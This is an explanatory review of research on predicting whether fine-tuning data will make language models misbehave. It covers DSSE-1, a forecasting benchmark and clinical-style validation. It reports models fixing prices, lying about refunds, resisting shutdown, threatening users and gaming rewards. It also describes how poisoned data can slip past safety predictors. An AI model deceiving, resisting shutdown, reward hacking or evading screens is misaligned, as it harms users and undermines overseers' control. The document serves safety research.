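In May 2026, Anthropic reported that part of the training for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on the market, had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. That part covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents (AI systems that try to cheat or exploit the model), and Anthropic left it out of the next version, Opus 4.8. Someone who read the training data beforehand might have guessed this side effect, since bluffing helps in a negotiation. But machine-learning researchers who tried to guess the side effects of other datasets did only slightly better than chance. Language models did better, though mainly when they could choose from a short list of possible answers.

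The dishonesty had shown up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post by Andon Labs, which made the simulation, reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found no instances of the other behaviors.

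Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. At the highest effort setting, it ended the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. The most useful forecast would have identified which part of the training taught dishonesty, because removing all of it seems to have made the model lose a real skill.

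The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of removing the training. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did badly partly because it reasoned at much greater length and so lost track of earlier events. The gap was smaller at a lower effort setting, $5,787 against $7,971. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in similar ways, so the business training may not have been the only cause.

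It is also unclear how well this case fits the forecasting problem. Ye and colleagues write that the problem was discovered after release, but Anthropic does not say when. Anthropic cites the case as an example of how "training environments" affect alignment. That term usually refers to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions, so there may have been no fixed set of answers to read.

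### A collection of datasets with side effects

Researchers had documented only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test a forecasting method properly. Ye and colleagues have now released 6,575 in a collection called DSSE-1. Each contains about 150 prompts with answers, and each made Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, show one of eight behaviors more often:

- encouraging self-harm
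- suggesting driving after drinking
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- talking like someone from the nineteenth century
- acting distressed when criticized
- recommending academic careers
- siding with a superior civilization against humanity

Automated searches found datasets that read like ordinary training data and give little hint of the side effect they produce. One of them consists of everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

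Many of the effects are small. To measure them, Ye and colleagues sampled one answer to each of 75 to 96 test prompts and had Claude Opus 4.8 score it. A dataset qualified if the average score was above the original model's normal range and at least three answers showed some sign of the behavior. The original model never threatened users, so three answers out of 96 were enough for that behavior. If each of the three showed only a faint sign, scored 0.2, the average would be about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

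Some effects may also have little to do with the particular dataset. Ye and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before fine-tuning, so they count a change as a side effect even if almost any fine-tuning would cause it. Resistance to shutdown may be partly due to fine-tuning in general. The original model often answered questions about its own shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and Ye and colleagues believe fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with the questions. Training on ordinary datasets of the same size would show how much of the effect occurs regardless of the dataset.

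### Researchers compared with language models

Ye and colleagues tested whether 25 machine-learning researchers could foresee these effects. They chose 64 datasets, eight for each of eight behaviors. Participants saw ten examples from a dataset, could open the rest, and guessed which behavior it caused. Four participants failed an attention check, in which the dataset openly displayed the behavior. The other 21 made 168 guesses.

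After the study, many datasets turned out to cause more than one behavior. The main results therefore count a guess as correct if it names any behavior the dataset caused, which raises the expected score of a random guess from 12.5% to 50%. The table shows results under both scoring methods, along with the score for always answering "resists shutdown", which was true of 67% of the datasets.

| A guess is correct if it names | Random guess | Always "resists shutdown" | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
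|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset caused | 50% | about 67% | 63% | 86% |
| The behavior the search had targeted | 12.5% | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

By the first measure, the researchers did slightly worse than someone who gave the same answer every time without looking at the data. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, beat that constant answer by 19 points and random guessing by 36.

The second row better measures what a reader can learn from the data, because no constant answer does well on it. GPT-5.6 Sol named the targeted behavior in 57% of trials. In the other 43%, it usually answered "resists shutdown". Its answers in those trials were correct about two-thirds of the time, roughly what the constant answer would score across all the datasets. The researchers named the targeted behavior in only 21% of trials, though that is probably better than chance.

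The comparison somewhat favored the language models that Ye and colleagues use as auditors, because they read each dataset in full. Participants opened more than the first ten examples in only 35% of trials and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each trial. They might have done better with an hour per dataset. They had some sense of how hard the task was, since their accuracy rose with their stated confidence and they described most of their answers as educated guesses.

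People and language models also tended to fail on the same datasets. Three versions of GPT-5.6 tried to identify each dataset's targeted behavior. Participants scored 24 points above chance on datasets where all three models succeeded, but only 5 points above where all three failed. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, which contradicts its chart and conclusion.) If this holds more widely, a person who checks data after a language model has approved it will catch few of the problems the model missed.

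Developers face a harder task than the participants did, because nobody gives them a list of eight possible side effects. Ye and colleagues tested a situation closer to this by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to read each dataset in the collection and list up to four effects it expected. A second copy of the model compared each list with the targeted behavior. It found a full match for 19% of the datasets, a partial match for 37%, and a weak match or none for 44%. Some apparent misses may have correctly described another effect of the same dataset, but Ye and colleagues estimate that this makes only a modest difference.

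These percentages don't measure how often a language model would catch a side effect in ordinary training data. The collection is harder than usual because the searches favored datasets whose effects other language models had failed to predict. But it includes only datasets that have an effect, which makes the task easier and leaves no harmless datasets on which to measure false alarms.

Using a stronger model may not help much. The most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 versions was the most accurate on datasets from some search methods, but a cheaper version was more accurate on datasets from others.

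### Do side effects carry over to other models?

Reading the data can reveal a side effect only if the effect depends mainly on the text. Subliminal learning usually depends on a shared base model as well. If most side effects worked that way, a reader who knew nothing about the base model would have little chance of predicting them.

The effects in DSSE-1 transfer to other models much more widely. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models and three larger Qwen3 models on the datasets, and 72% of the datasets caused the targeted behavior in all five. More than 90% worked on the Llama models, and 82% worked on Qwen3-14B, which is eight times the size of the model used in the search. The rate varied by behavior, from 85% for the nineteenth-century persona to 55% for drunk driving.

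Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data, which would make it reasonable to try to predict them from the data alone. Their conclusion is probably right for most of the collection, but their test for transfer was lenient. A dataset passed if it raised the behavior even slightly above the new model's normal range, and increases caused by fine-tuning in general also counted. Tang and colleagues tested subliminal learning more strictly, using control students. Because the tests differed, the two sets of results conflict less than the percentages make it seem.

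Side effects that were harder to predict were also less likely to transfer to other models. Of the datasets whose behavior the auditors identified, 84% affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those that no auditor got right. Perhaps the unpredictable effects depend on patterns that matter only to certain models, as in subliminal learning. If so, reading the data would miss the side effects that developers most need to be warned about.

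Chance is another possible explanation. The searches tried a very large number of datasets, so some will have seemed to cause a behavior because of one lucky training run. The final check would not have removed these, because it used a new judge to score the same answers from the same trained model. Ye and colleagues report that some datasets lost their effect when they trained on them again. A side effect that came from luck would be hard to predict from the data and would also fail to transfer to other models. To separate the two explanations, one could retrain Qwen3-1.7B on the datasets that no auditor got right. If the effects usually return in that model but not in others, they depend on the model, but if they often fail to return, many of them were due to chance.

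### Forecasting whether a failure will emerge

Chen and colleagues asked how likely it is that training a given model on a given dataset will make a particular type of failure, such as deception, clearly more common. This question is closer to a developer's decision. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

Unlike DSSE-1, the benchmark includes harmless data. Six datasets contain ordinary questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. Ten contain examples of one kind of failure in one field, written so that a safety monitor would not flag them. The other 16 are based on two real collections, Dolci and UltraChat, with failures mixed in at rates of 0% to 50%.

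The forecasting method divides the work between language models and a simple formula. GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns and how common they are. A language model then reads the report and rates how coherently the data pushes toward each type of failure. The formula combines four numbers:

- *α* is how often this type of failure emerged in the training runs used to build the forecaster.
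- *γ* is the rating for this type of failure, averaged over five readings.
- *B* is the highest rating the dataset received for any type of failure.
- *b* is how often the base model already picks the misaligned option on the test questions.

A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3B + w_4b)}}$$

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights *w* on results from the 12 weaker models, then tested the forecaster on 426 cases that paired the five strongest models with held-out datasets. The failure occurred in about 22% of these cases.

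The table gives two measures of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if it did not), and lower is better. Always forecasting 22% would give a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17.

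| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the four numbers | 0.80 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| Inkling (an open model), fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models that only read the data | 0.65 | – |
| Inkling without fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.190 |
| Each model forecasting its own behavior | 0.45 | – |
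| Always forecasting 22% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The regression was the best forecaster on both measures. Its Brier score was about 22% lower than the constant forecast's, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.22. The regression is useful, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Given the same four numbers as the regression, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that always forecasting 22% would have given a better Brier score. A developer could use its forecasts to decide which datasets to examine first, but not to estimate how likely a failure is.

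Without those numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing. It was right 48.8% of the time on a version of the test in which half the failures emerged. The same model had done far better than the human experts on DSSE-1, probably because the two tests asked different questions. Every dataset in DSSE-1 was given as having a side effect, and the model only had to choose the most likely of eight. Here it had to judge whether an effect would be large enough to count, which depends on the model being trained and the training recipe as well as the content of the data. A language model may be able to predict what a dataset would teach but not whether 1,000 examples are enough to teach it.

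The regression seems to work mainly by detecting corrupted data. It relies almost entirely on *B*, the strongest push toward any kind of failure, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure types that emerged. Emergent misalignment would lead one to expect this. Most of the harmful datasets in the benchmark contain bad answers that a careful reader can find, so the method might do much worse on DSSE-1, where many datasets look as ordinary as real training data.

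The small number of held-out datasets also limits what the test can show. With five models and 16 types of failure, each dataset can supply up to 80 cases, so the 426 cases could come from as few as six datasets, and probably don't come from many more. Cases that share a dataset are not independent, so the accuracy could be quite different on new data. Chen and colleagues again got an AUROC of about 0.80 when they chose the held-out models and datasets at random, which is somewhat reassuring, although the datasets still came from the same 32.

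Reading the data has the practical advantage of requiring no access to the model's internals. The method in *From Data to Behavior* needs a model's activations, which outsiders cannot get for a closed model such as GPT-4.1, one of the five models in the test.

### Using the forecasts to clean the data

A warning about a whole dataset is more useful if it helps find the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the forecasts and the reasons for them, and it removed suspicious examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations. They then fine-tuned four models on what was left. On multiple-choice questions, these models were less misaligned than models trained on all the data. They also did at least as well as models trained on data that a language model had filtered without the forecasts.

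It is less clear that the choice of examples made the difference. Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they compared their method with removing the same number of examples at random. The benefit was also uncertain in open conversation. In Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model probes another, GPT-4.1's score for concerning behavior rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, but the error bars overlapped. The forecaster had learned only from multiple-choice results, which may be one reason the benefit was uncertain in conversation.

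### Training a model to predict its own generalization

A model might have an advantage in forecasting its own behavior if it knew something about how training would change it. Chen and colleagues found no sign of such an advantage, since the models that forecast their own behavior had an AUROC below 0.5. But the five models in the test set are weaker than the best forecasters, so they may be worse at forecasting in general.

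Researchers have also tried to train models to foresee side effects. Showing a model some of the data in its prompt is not enough to predict the effects of fine-tuning, because a model can respond differently to examples it reads than to examples it trains on. For instance, fine-tuning on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but only including the code in the prompt did not.

The proposed solution has three steps:

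1. Fine-tune separate copies of a model on many different datasets.
2. Ask each copy questions on other subjects and record its answers.
3. Train the original model to give the same answers when it sees only a few examples from the corresponding dataset in its prompt.

Suppose a copy of a model is trained on reckless career advice and then tells a user to put all their savings into the stock market. The original model learns to give the same answer to that question when it is first shown a few examples of the career advice. If it learns the general pattern, it should imitate the effect of a new dataset without further training.

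Early experiments used 100 kinds of advice, half for training and half for testing. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict how harmful a fine-tuned model's answers would be, and beat every simpler method tested. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did worse than a baseline that ignored which dataset the fine-tuned model had trained on.

These side effects were easy to guess, however, because anyone who knows about emergent misalignment and sees bad career advice in the data would expect the model to give bad financial advice too. The researchers also tried to create surprising side effects, such as those that earlier work found in much larger models, but could not do so in models with up to 14 billion parameters. DSSE-1 could now provide surprising test cases, because its side effects appear in a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and both people and language models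 failed to predict many of them.

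## What would count as a validated predictor of safety-relevant behavior?

A developer who relies on a predictor to decide which data are safe needs to know that it works on new data and new models, and that its errors are tolerable. Medical researchers have long faced this problem. They publish thousands of prediction models a year, such as formulas that estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, and reviews often find weak methods and incomplete reporting, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024).

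Many of these formulas do worse on new patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 predictors of cardiovascular disease. Their median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data (0.5 is no better than guessing). About a third of the drop came about because the new patients were more alike and so harder to tell apart.

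### What carries over from medicine

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report when they build or test a predictor. The items include how they defined and measured the outcome, where their data came from, why they had enough cases, and how performance varied between places such as hospitals. Researchers should also publish the predictor in enough detail for others to test it. The checklist does not grade a study's quality, but reviewers can do that with a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, which *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes as 34 questions about how researchers built and evaluated a predictor.

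In medicine, internal validation tests a predictor on the population used to develop it, such as patients from the same hospitals. External validation tests it on new patients, usually from another place or a later time. In fine-tuning, a training run corresponds to a patient, and a data source or model family corresponds to a hospital.

Fine-tuning differs from the medical case in two ways. A hospital's patients come from a real population, so researchers can count how many have a disease, but nobody knows what share of the datasets that developers consider would cause a given side effect. On the other hand, a patient has only one outcome, while a developer can train the same model on the same data several times and measure how much the result varies.

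Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that no predictor is permanently validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. Language models change faster than patients do, so a "validated" predictor of the side effects of fine-tuning can only mean one that has passed suitable tests within a stated range and that somebody keeps testing.

### Fix the behavior and the threshold first

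Researchers should decide which behavior they are forecasting, and how large a change counts, before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose whichever result fits the forecast. Suppose they fine-tune a model on a harmless dataset and test it for 16 kinds of misbehavior, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 56%, and any false positive would seem to confirm a vague forecast of "some misalignment."

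Chen and colleagues used a fixed rule, which required a statistically significant increase that also exceeded a floor:

$$\tau = \mu + K\sigma$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the increases after training the same model on six harmless datasets. If harmless data raise the rate by an average of 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and *K* is 2, the floor is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points. Chen and colleagues chose *K* for each model so that no more than about 5% of results on other harmless data would count as failures. Without the floor, an increase of half a point could count as a failure, because with 200 questions even a tiny shift can be statistically significant.

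TRIPOD+AI also covers whether the people who assessed the outcome were blind to other information. An LLM judge that scores a fine-tuned model's answers should likewise not see the training data or the forecast, since either could influence its scores.

### Hold out whole datasets and whole model families

Testing a predictor on a random split of training runs, as Luo and colleagues did for TuneAhead, gives weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) advises against random splits in general, because they leave less data for both building and testing the model, and the test cases still come from the same source as the training cases.

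A program that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. When researchers compared patients who were similar in age, pain, scanner type, order priority and other respects, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The program had apparently relied on clues such as the type of scanner. A predictor of side effects could similarly learn to recognize data derived from Alpaca, which tend to weaken refusals, without identifying what makes the data weaken them.

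A better method is internal-external cross-validation. Researchers leave out one source, build the predictor on the others, test it on the one they left out, and repeat for every source. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues give the example of a predictor of clinical deterioration in covid-19 patients, which had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.77 in each of nine British regions. For fine-tuning, researchers could leave out one source of data and one model family at a time.

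Chen and colleagues came closest to this, because every test case paired a new model with a new dataset. But six of their nine test datasets were versions of UltraChat. Of the five test models, all but DeepSeek-V3.1 also came from the same family as a model used to build the forecaster, as GPT-4.1 did with GPT-4.1 mini.

Validation also requires enough harmful cases. In medicine, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 cases with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Chen and colleagues had 95, just under that minimum, but these came from only nine datasets.

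### Train on each dataset more than once

A forecast may be wrong because the predictor is bad or because the outcome varies by chance between training runs. Researchers can't tell which with only one run per dataset. If a dataset makes a model deceptive in 70% of runs, a perfect predictor would forecast 70%, and its expected Brier score would still be 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

Two runs per dataset are enough to estimate this limit across a large collection. If the behavior appears in a share *q* of runs, two runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the best possible Brier score is half of that. So if two runs disagree for 20% of datasets, no predictor of single runs can score below 0.10.

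Without repeated runs, nobody knows how close Chen and colleagues' forecaster came to this limit. They estimated that 2.2% of their outcomes would change if the same models answered the test questions again, but this leaves out variation from training. That variation could be large, since some datasets in DSSE-1 no longer produced their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again.

### Compare the predictor with simpler ones

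A complicated predictor is only worth using if it beats simpler ones on the same cases. Four comparisons would rule out the most likely trivial explanations for its success.

| Simple predictor | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting the most common outcome | The complicated predictor has learned only how common the behavior is |
| Average response length | It may be reacting to length instead of content |
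| A content filter | It finds only openly harmful data, which developers can already remove |
| A short probe run, followed by tests of behavior | Analyzing the data adds nothing to training on it briefly |

The researchers who guessed side effects for Ye and colleagues would have failed the first comparison. The probe run is probably the hardest to beat, but it takes more compute and could miss side effects that appear only later in training. A statistic that predicts slightly worse than a probe run could still be useful for screening thousands of datasets.

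### Check that the probabilities are right

A predictor can rank datasets well and still give misleading probabilities. Dividing all its forecasts by 100 would turn a 90% risk into 0.9% but leave its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends reporting calibration, which is how closely the forecasts match the actual rates, along with AUROC.

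When conditions change, a predictor's calibration often fails before its ranking does. EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, ranked patients in Britain and Ireland by risk about equally well throughout 2001 to 2011. Over that period, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

One summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort *n* forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast *f* in each bin *B* with the observed rate *o*:

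$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\lvert o_m - f_m \rvert$$

Suppose that 15 of 100 datasets given a 10% chance of being harmful turn out to be harmful, as do 30 of 100 given a 40% chance. The errors are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the average is 7.5 points, or 0.075. On this measure, Chen and colleagues' forecaster had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for language models that gave probabilities directly.

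*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns that calibration error depends on how researchers choose the bins. A predictor can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If 2% of datasets are harmful, always forecasting 2% gives a calibration error of zero but doesn't help researchers choose between datasets.

### When harmful datasets are rare

Suppose a developer uses a predictor to screen 1,000 datasets, 20 of which would cause a harmful side effect. The predictor correctly classifies 90% of the harmful datasets and 90% of the harmless ones.

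| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 16%, are real. Labeling every dataset "harmless" would be right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the predictor, but would find none of the harmful datasets. The predictor still helps, because only about 0.2% of the datasets it clears are harmful, compared with 2% overall.

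The same predictor would look much better in a typical research test. If half of the 1,000 datasets were harmful, it would raise 500 alarms, and 450 would be correct. Forecast probabilities also depend on how common failures are. About 22% of the cases in Chen and colleagues' test were failures. If only 2% were failures, and the forecaster distinguished them from the other cases equally well, its 50% forecasts should be lowered to about 7%.

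Whether 98 false alarms are too many depends on their consequences. Each one takes time to investigate and may lead a developer to discard useful data. After a miss, the developer loses a training run if it catches the problem in tests before release; otherwise, users get a harmful model.

Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm and *V* the value of catching a harmful dataset, minus the cost of investigating it. The predictor is better than no screening if 18*V* is greater than 98*C*, or *V* is more than about 5.4 times *C*. Investigating all 1,000 datasets would catch 2 more harmful ones but add 882 false alarms, so it is better than using the predictor only if *V* is more than 441 times *C*. The predictor is the best of the three options when *V* is between about 5.4 and 441 times *C*. If a side effect could cause a catastrophe, the developer might reasonably investigate every dataset.

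Doctors make a similar judgment when they choose the risk at which to act. For a predictor of ovarian cancer, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues describe a common threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Clinicians they consulted suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

Net benefit combines catches and false alarms into one number for a chosen threshold *t*:

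$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 5%, one catch is worth 19 false alarms. The predictor's net benefit is 0.018 − 0.098/19, or about 0.013, equivalent to finding 13 harmful datasets per 1,000 with no false alarms. Investigating nothing gives 0, and investigating everything gives about −0.032. At a threshold of 20%, the predictor's net benefit is negative, so the developer would do better without it.

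A second test could remove many false alarms. If it were also right 90% of the time and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag about 16 harmful and 10 harmless datasets. But the errors may not be independent, since people and language models tended to fail on the same datasets in DSSE-1.

### State where the predictor applies

A predictor should come with a list of the conditions under which researchers tested it. These include the model families and sizes, the number of training examples, the learning rates, the number of passes over the data, and whether training used LoRA or updated every weight. The list should also include the proportion of harmful examples, since one harmful example in 1,000 is harder to detect than a dataset full of them.

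Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples. They trained the open models with LoRA for three passes over the data and let OpenAI's automatic system choose most settings for its models. Their results may not apply to datasets of a million examples or to full fine-tuning.

Tests of a predictor also go out of date when new model families appear. Before using a predictor on a new family, a developer should test it on a small set of that family's training runs, much as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a predictor.

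### What happens when people select data against the predictor

Even a well-tested predictor can become unreliable once developers use it to choose or revise data. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful datasets, and a developer keeps rewriting a flagged dataset and checking it again. If each rewrite leaves the harm in place but has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 rewrites passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

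A developer can exploit a predictor's mistakes without meaning to. An automated system that tries many versions of a dataset and keeps those with the best safety scores will select data that are safe, but also data that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Someone trying to poison the data would look for those mistakes deliberately. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

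DSSE-1 shows how selection can also mislead researchers. Ye and colleagues used a cheap LLM judge to search for datasets with side effects. When a stronger judge scored the same answers, only 72% of the 9,119 candidates still showed the effect. They had expected this and kept the stronger judge out of the search.

Developers could reserve one predictor for a final check and never use it to revise data. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* makes a similar distinction between checking trained models with a detector and using it to train them. The reserved predictor stops being useful if developers keep revising datasets that fail and testing them again. A validation study should therefore report the predictor's accuracy on undisguised data and how many revisions it takes to get a harmful dataset past it.

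### The limit set by reinforcement learning

All these tests assume that the training data exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, but the model generates the attempts it learns from, and these change as it trains. Developers can measure response length, perplexity and activations on the base model's answers, but those measurements describe only the start of the run.

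Rare behavior is a particular problem. Suppose the base model cheats on a programming task once in 1,000 attempts. A sample of 200 attempts would contain no cheating 82% of the time. Now suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 and every honest attempt earns 0.5. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If *β* is the strength of the penalty and training finds the ideal balance, the new probability of an attempt *y* is proportional to

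$$p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *p*₀ is its probability under the base model and *r* is its reward. With *β* = 0.05, the odds of cheating increase by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its frequency rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Real training may stop well short of this, but the example shows how something almost absent from the initial data can dominate the final model.

A predictor for reinforcement learning would have to identify which behavior the tasks and scoring rule reward. It could also update its forecast during the run, using the model's latest attempts. Chen and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work and suggest forecasting from early checkpoints. This gap matters because the business training that contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty probably involved reinforcement learning.

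### How the current methods score

The table shows how well six approaches meet the requirements. "Partly" means that researchers met part of the requirement, and "not shown" means that the main results do not establish that they met it.

| Method | Behavior and threshold fixed first | New datasets and model families | Repeated training | Simple predictors beaten | Calibrated probabilities | Range of training methods and sizes |
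|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Two models, 7–8B |
| Data2Behavior (the method in *From Data to Behavior*) | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Mainly Qwen, LoRA |
| Language-model auditors alone | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not shown | Small datasets, LoRA |
| Auditor's report with a regression | Yes | Partly | Not shown | Partly | Yes, within its test | 1,000 examples, mainly LoRA |
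| Similarity to safety data | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Five models, up to 13B |
| TuneAhead | Yes, for accuracy | Not shown | Partly | Yes, for accuracy | Not shown for safety | LoRA, three learning rates |

Projection difference, Data2Behavior and similarity to safety data partly count as validated predictors. They were tested on named behaviors, but no test applied one fixed rule to new datasets.

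Language-model auditors don't meet the requirements, mainly because Ye and colleagues gave them no harmless datasets and changed the scoring rule after the human study. Adding a regression, as Chen and colleagues did, comes closest. They compared it with seven simple baselines, but not with response length or a probe run.

TuneAhead has the strongest comparisons with simpler predictors, but it mainly predicts knowledge. Its closest measure to a safety outcome is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. TuneAhead's root-mean-square error on that test was 2.17 points, compared with 6.33 for perplexity. Luo and colleagues warn against treating TuneAhead as a safety filter.

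### A study that would meet the requirements

No method in the table has met all the requirements, but a study that tests them together would be feasible for supervised fine-tuning. It could focus on one behavior, such as lying to users, and proceed as follows:

1. **Register the plan.** Publish the test prompts, the judge's instructions, the smallest increase that counts, the complete predictor and the probability that triggers an alarm.
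2. **Choose new models and data.** Use two model families and 600 datasets from sources that played no part in building the predictor. Draw 300 at random from data that developers are really considering, and choose the other 300 because they seem likely to cause lying.
3. **Train twice.** Fine-tune one model from each family on every dataset with two random seeds, and have a judge who doesn't know the forecasts score the results.
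4. **Run the simple predictors.** Apply all four to the same cases and compare their net benefit at the registered threshold.
5. **Extend the range.** Repeat part of the study with larger models, larger datasets and full fine-tuning.
6. **Try to defeat the predictor.** Ask a separate team to revise harmful datasets until they pass, then retrain to check that the harm remains.

The random sample would be used to estimate how common the problem is and how many false alarms to expect. If none of its 300 datasets caused lying, the true rate would probably be below about 1%. But if the rate were 2%, the sample would contain only about six harmful datasets, too few to measure how often the predictor misses one. The other 300 datasets are meant to include at least 100 harmful ones, and the researchers would add more if there were fewer than that. They would then have to adjust the forecasts to the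 rate in the random sample.

The third step would take 2,400 training runs. TuneAhead's runs on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 3 GPU-hours each. At that rate, training would take 7,200 GPU-hours, not counting testing the models or extending the range. Reinforcement learning would need a separate study that holds out whole sets of tasks and scoring rules, and its runs would probably use much more compute.
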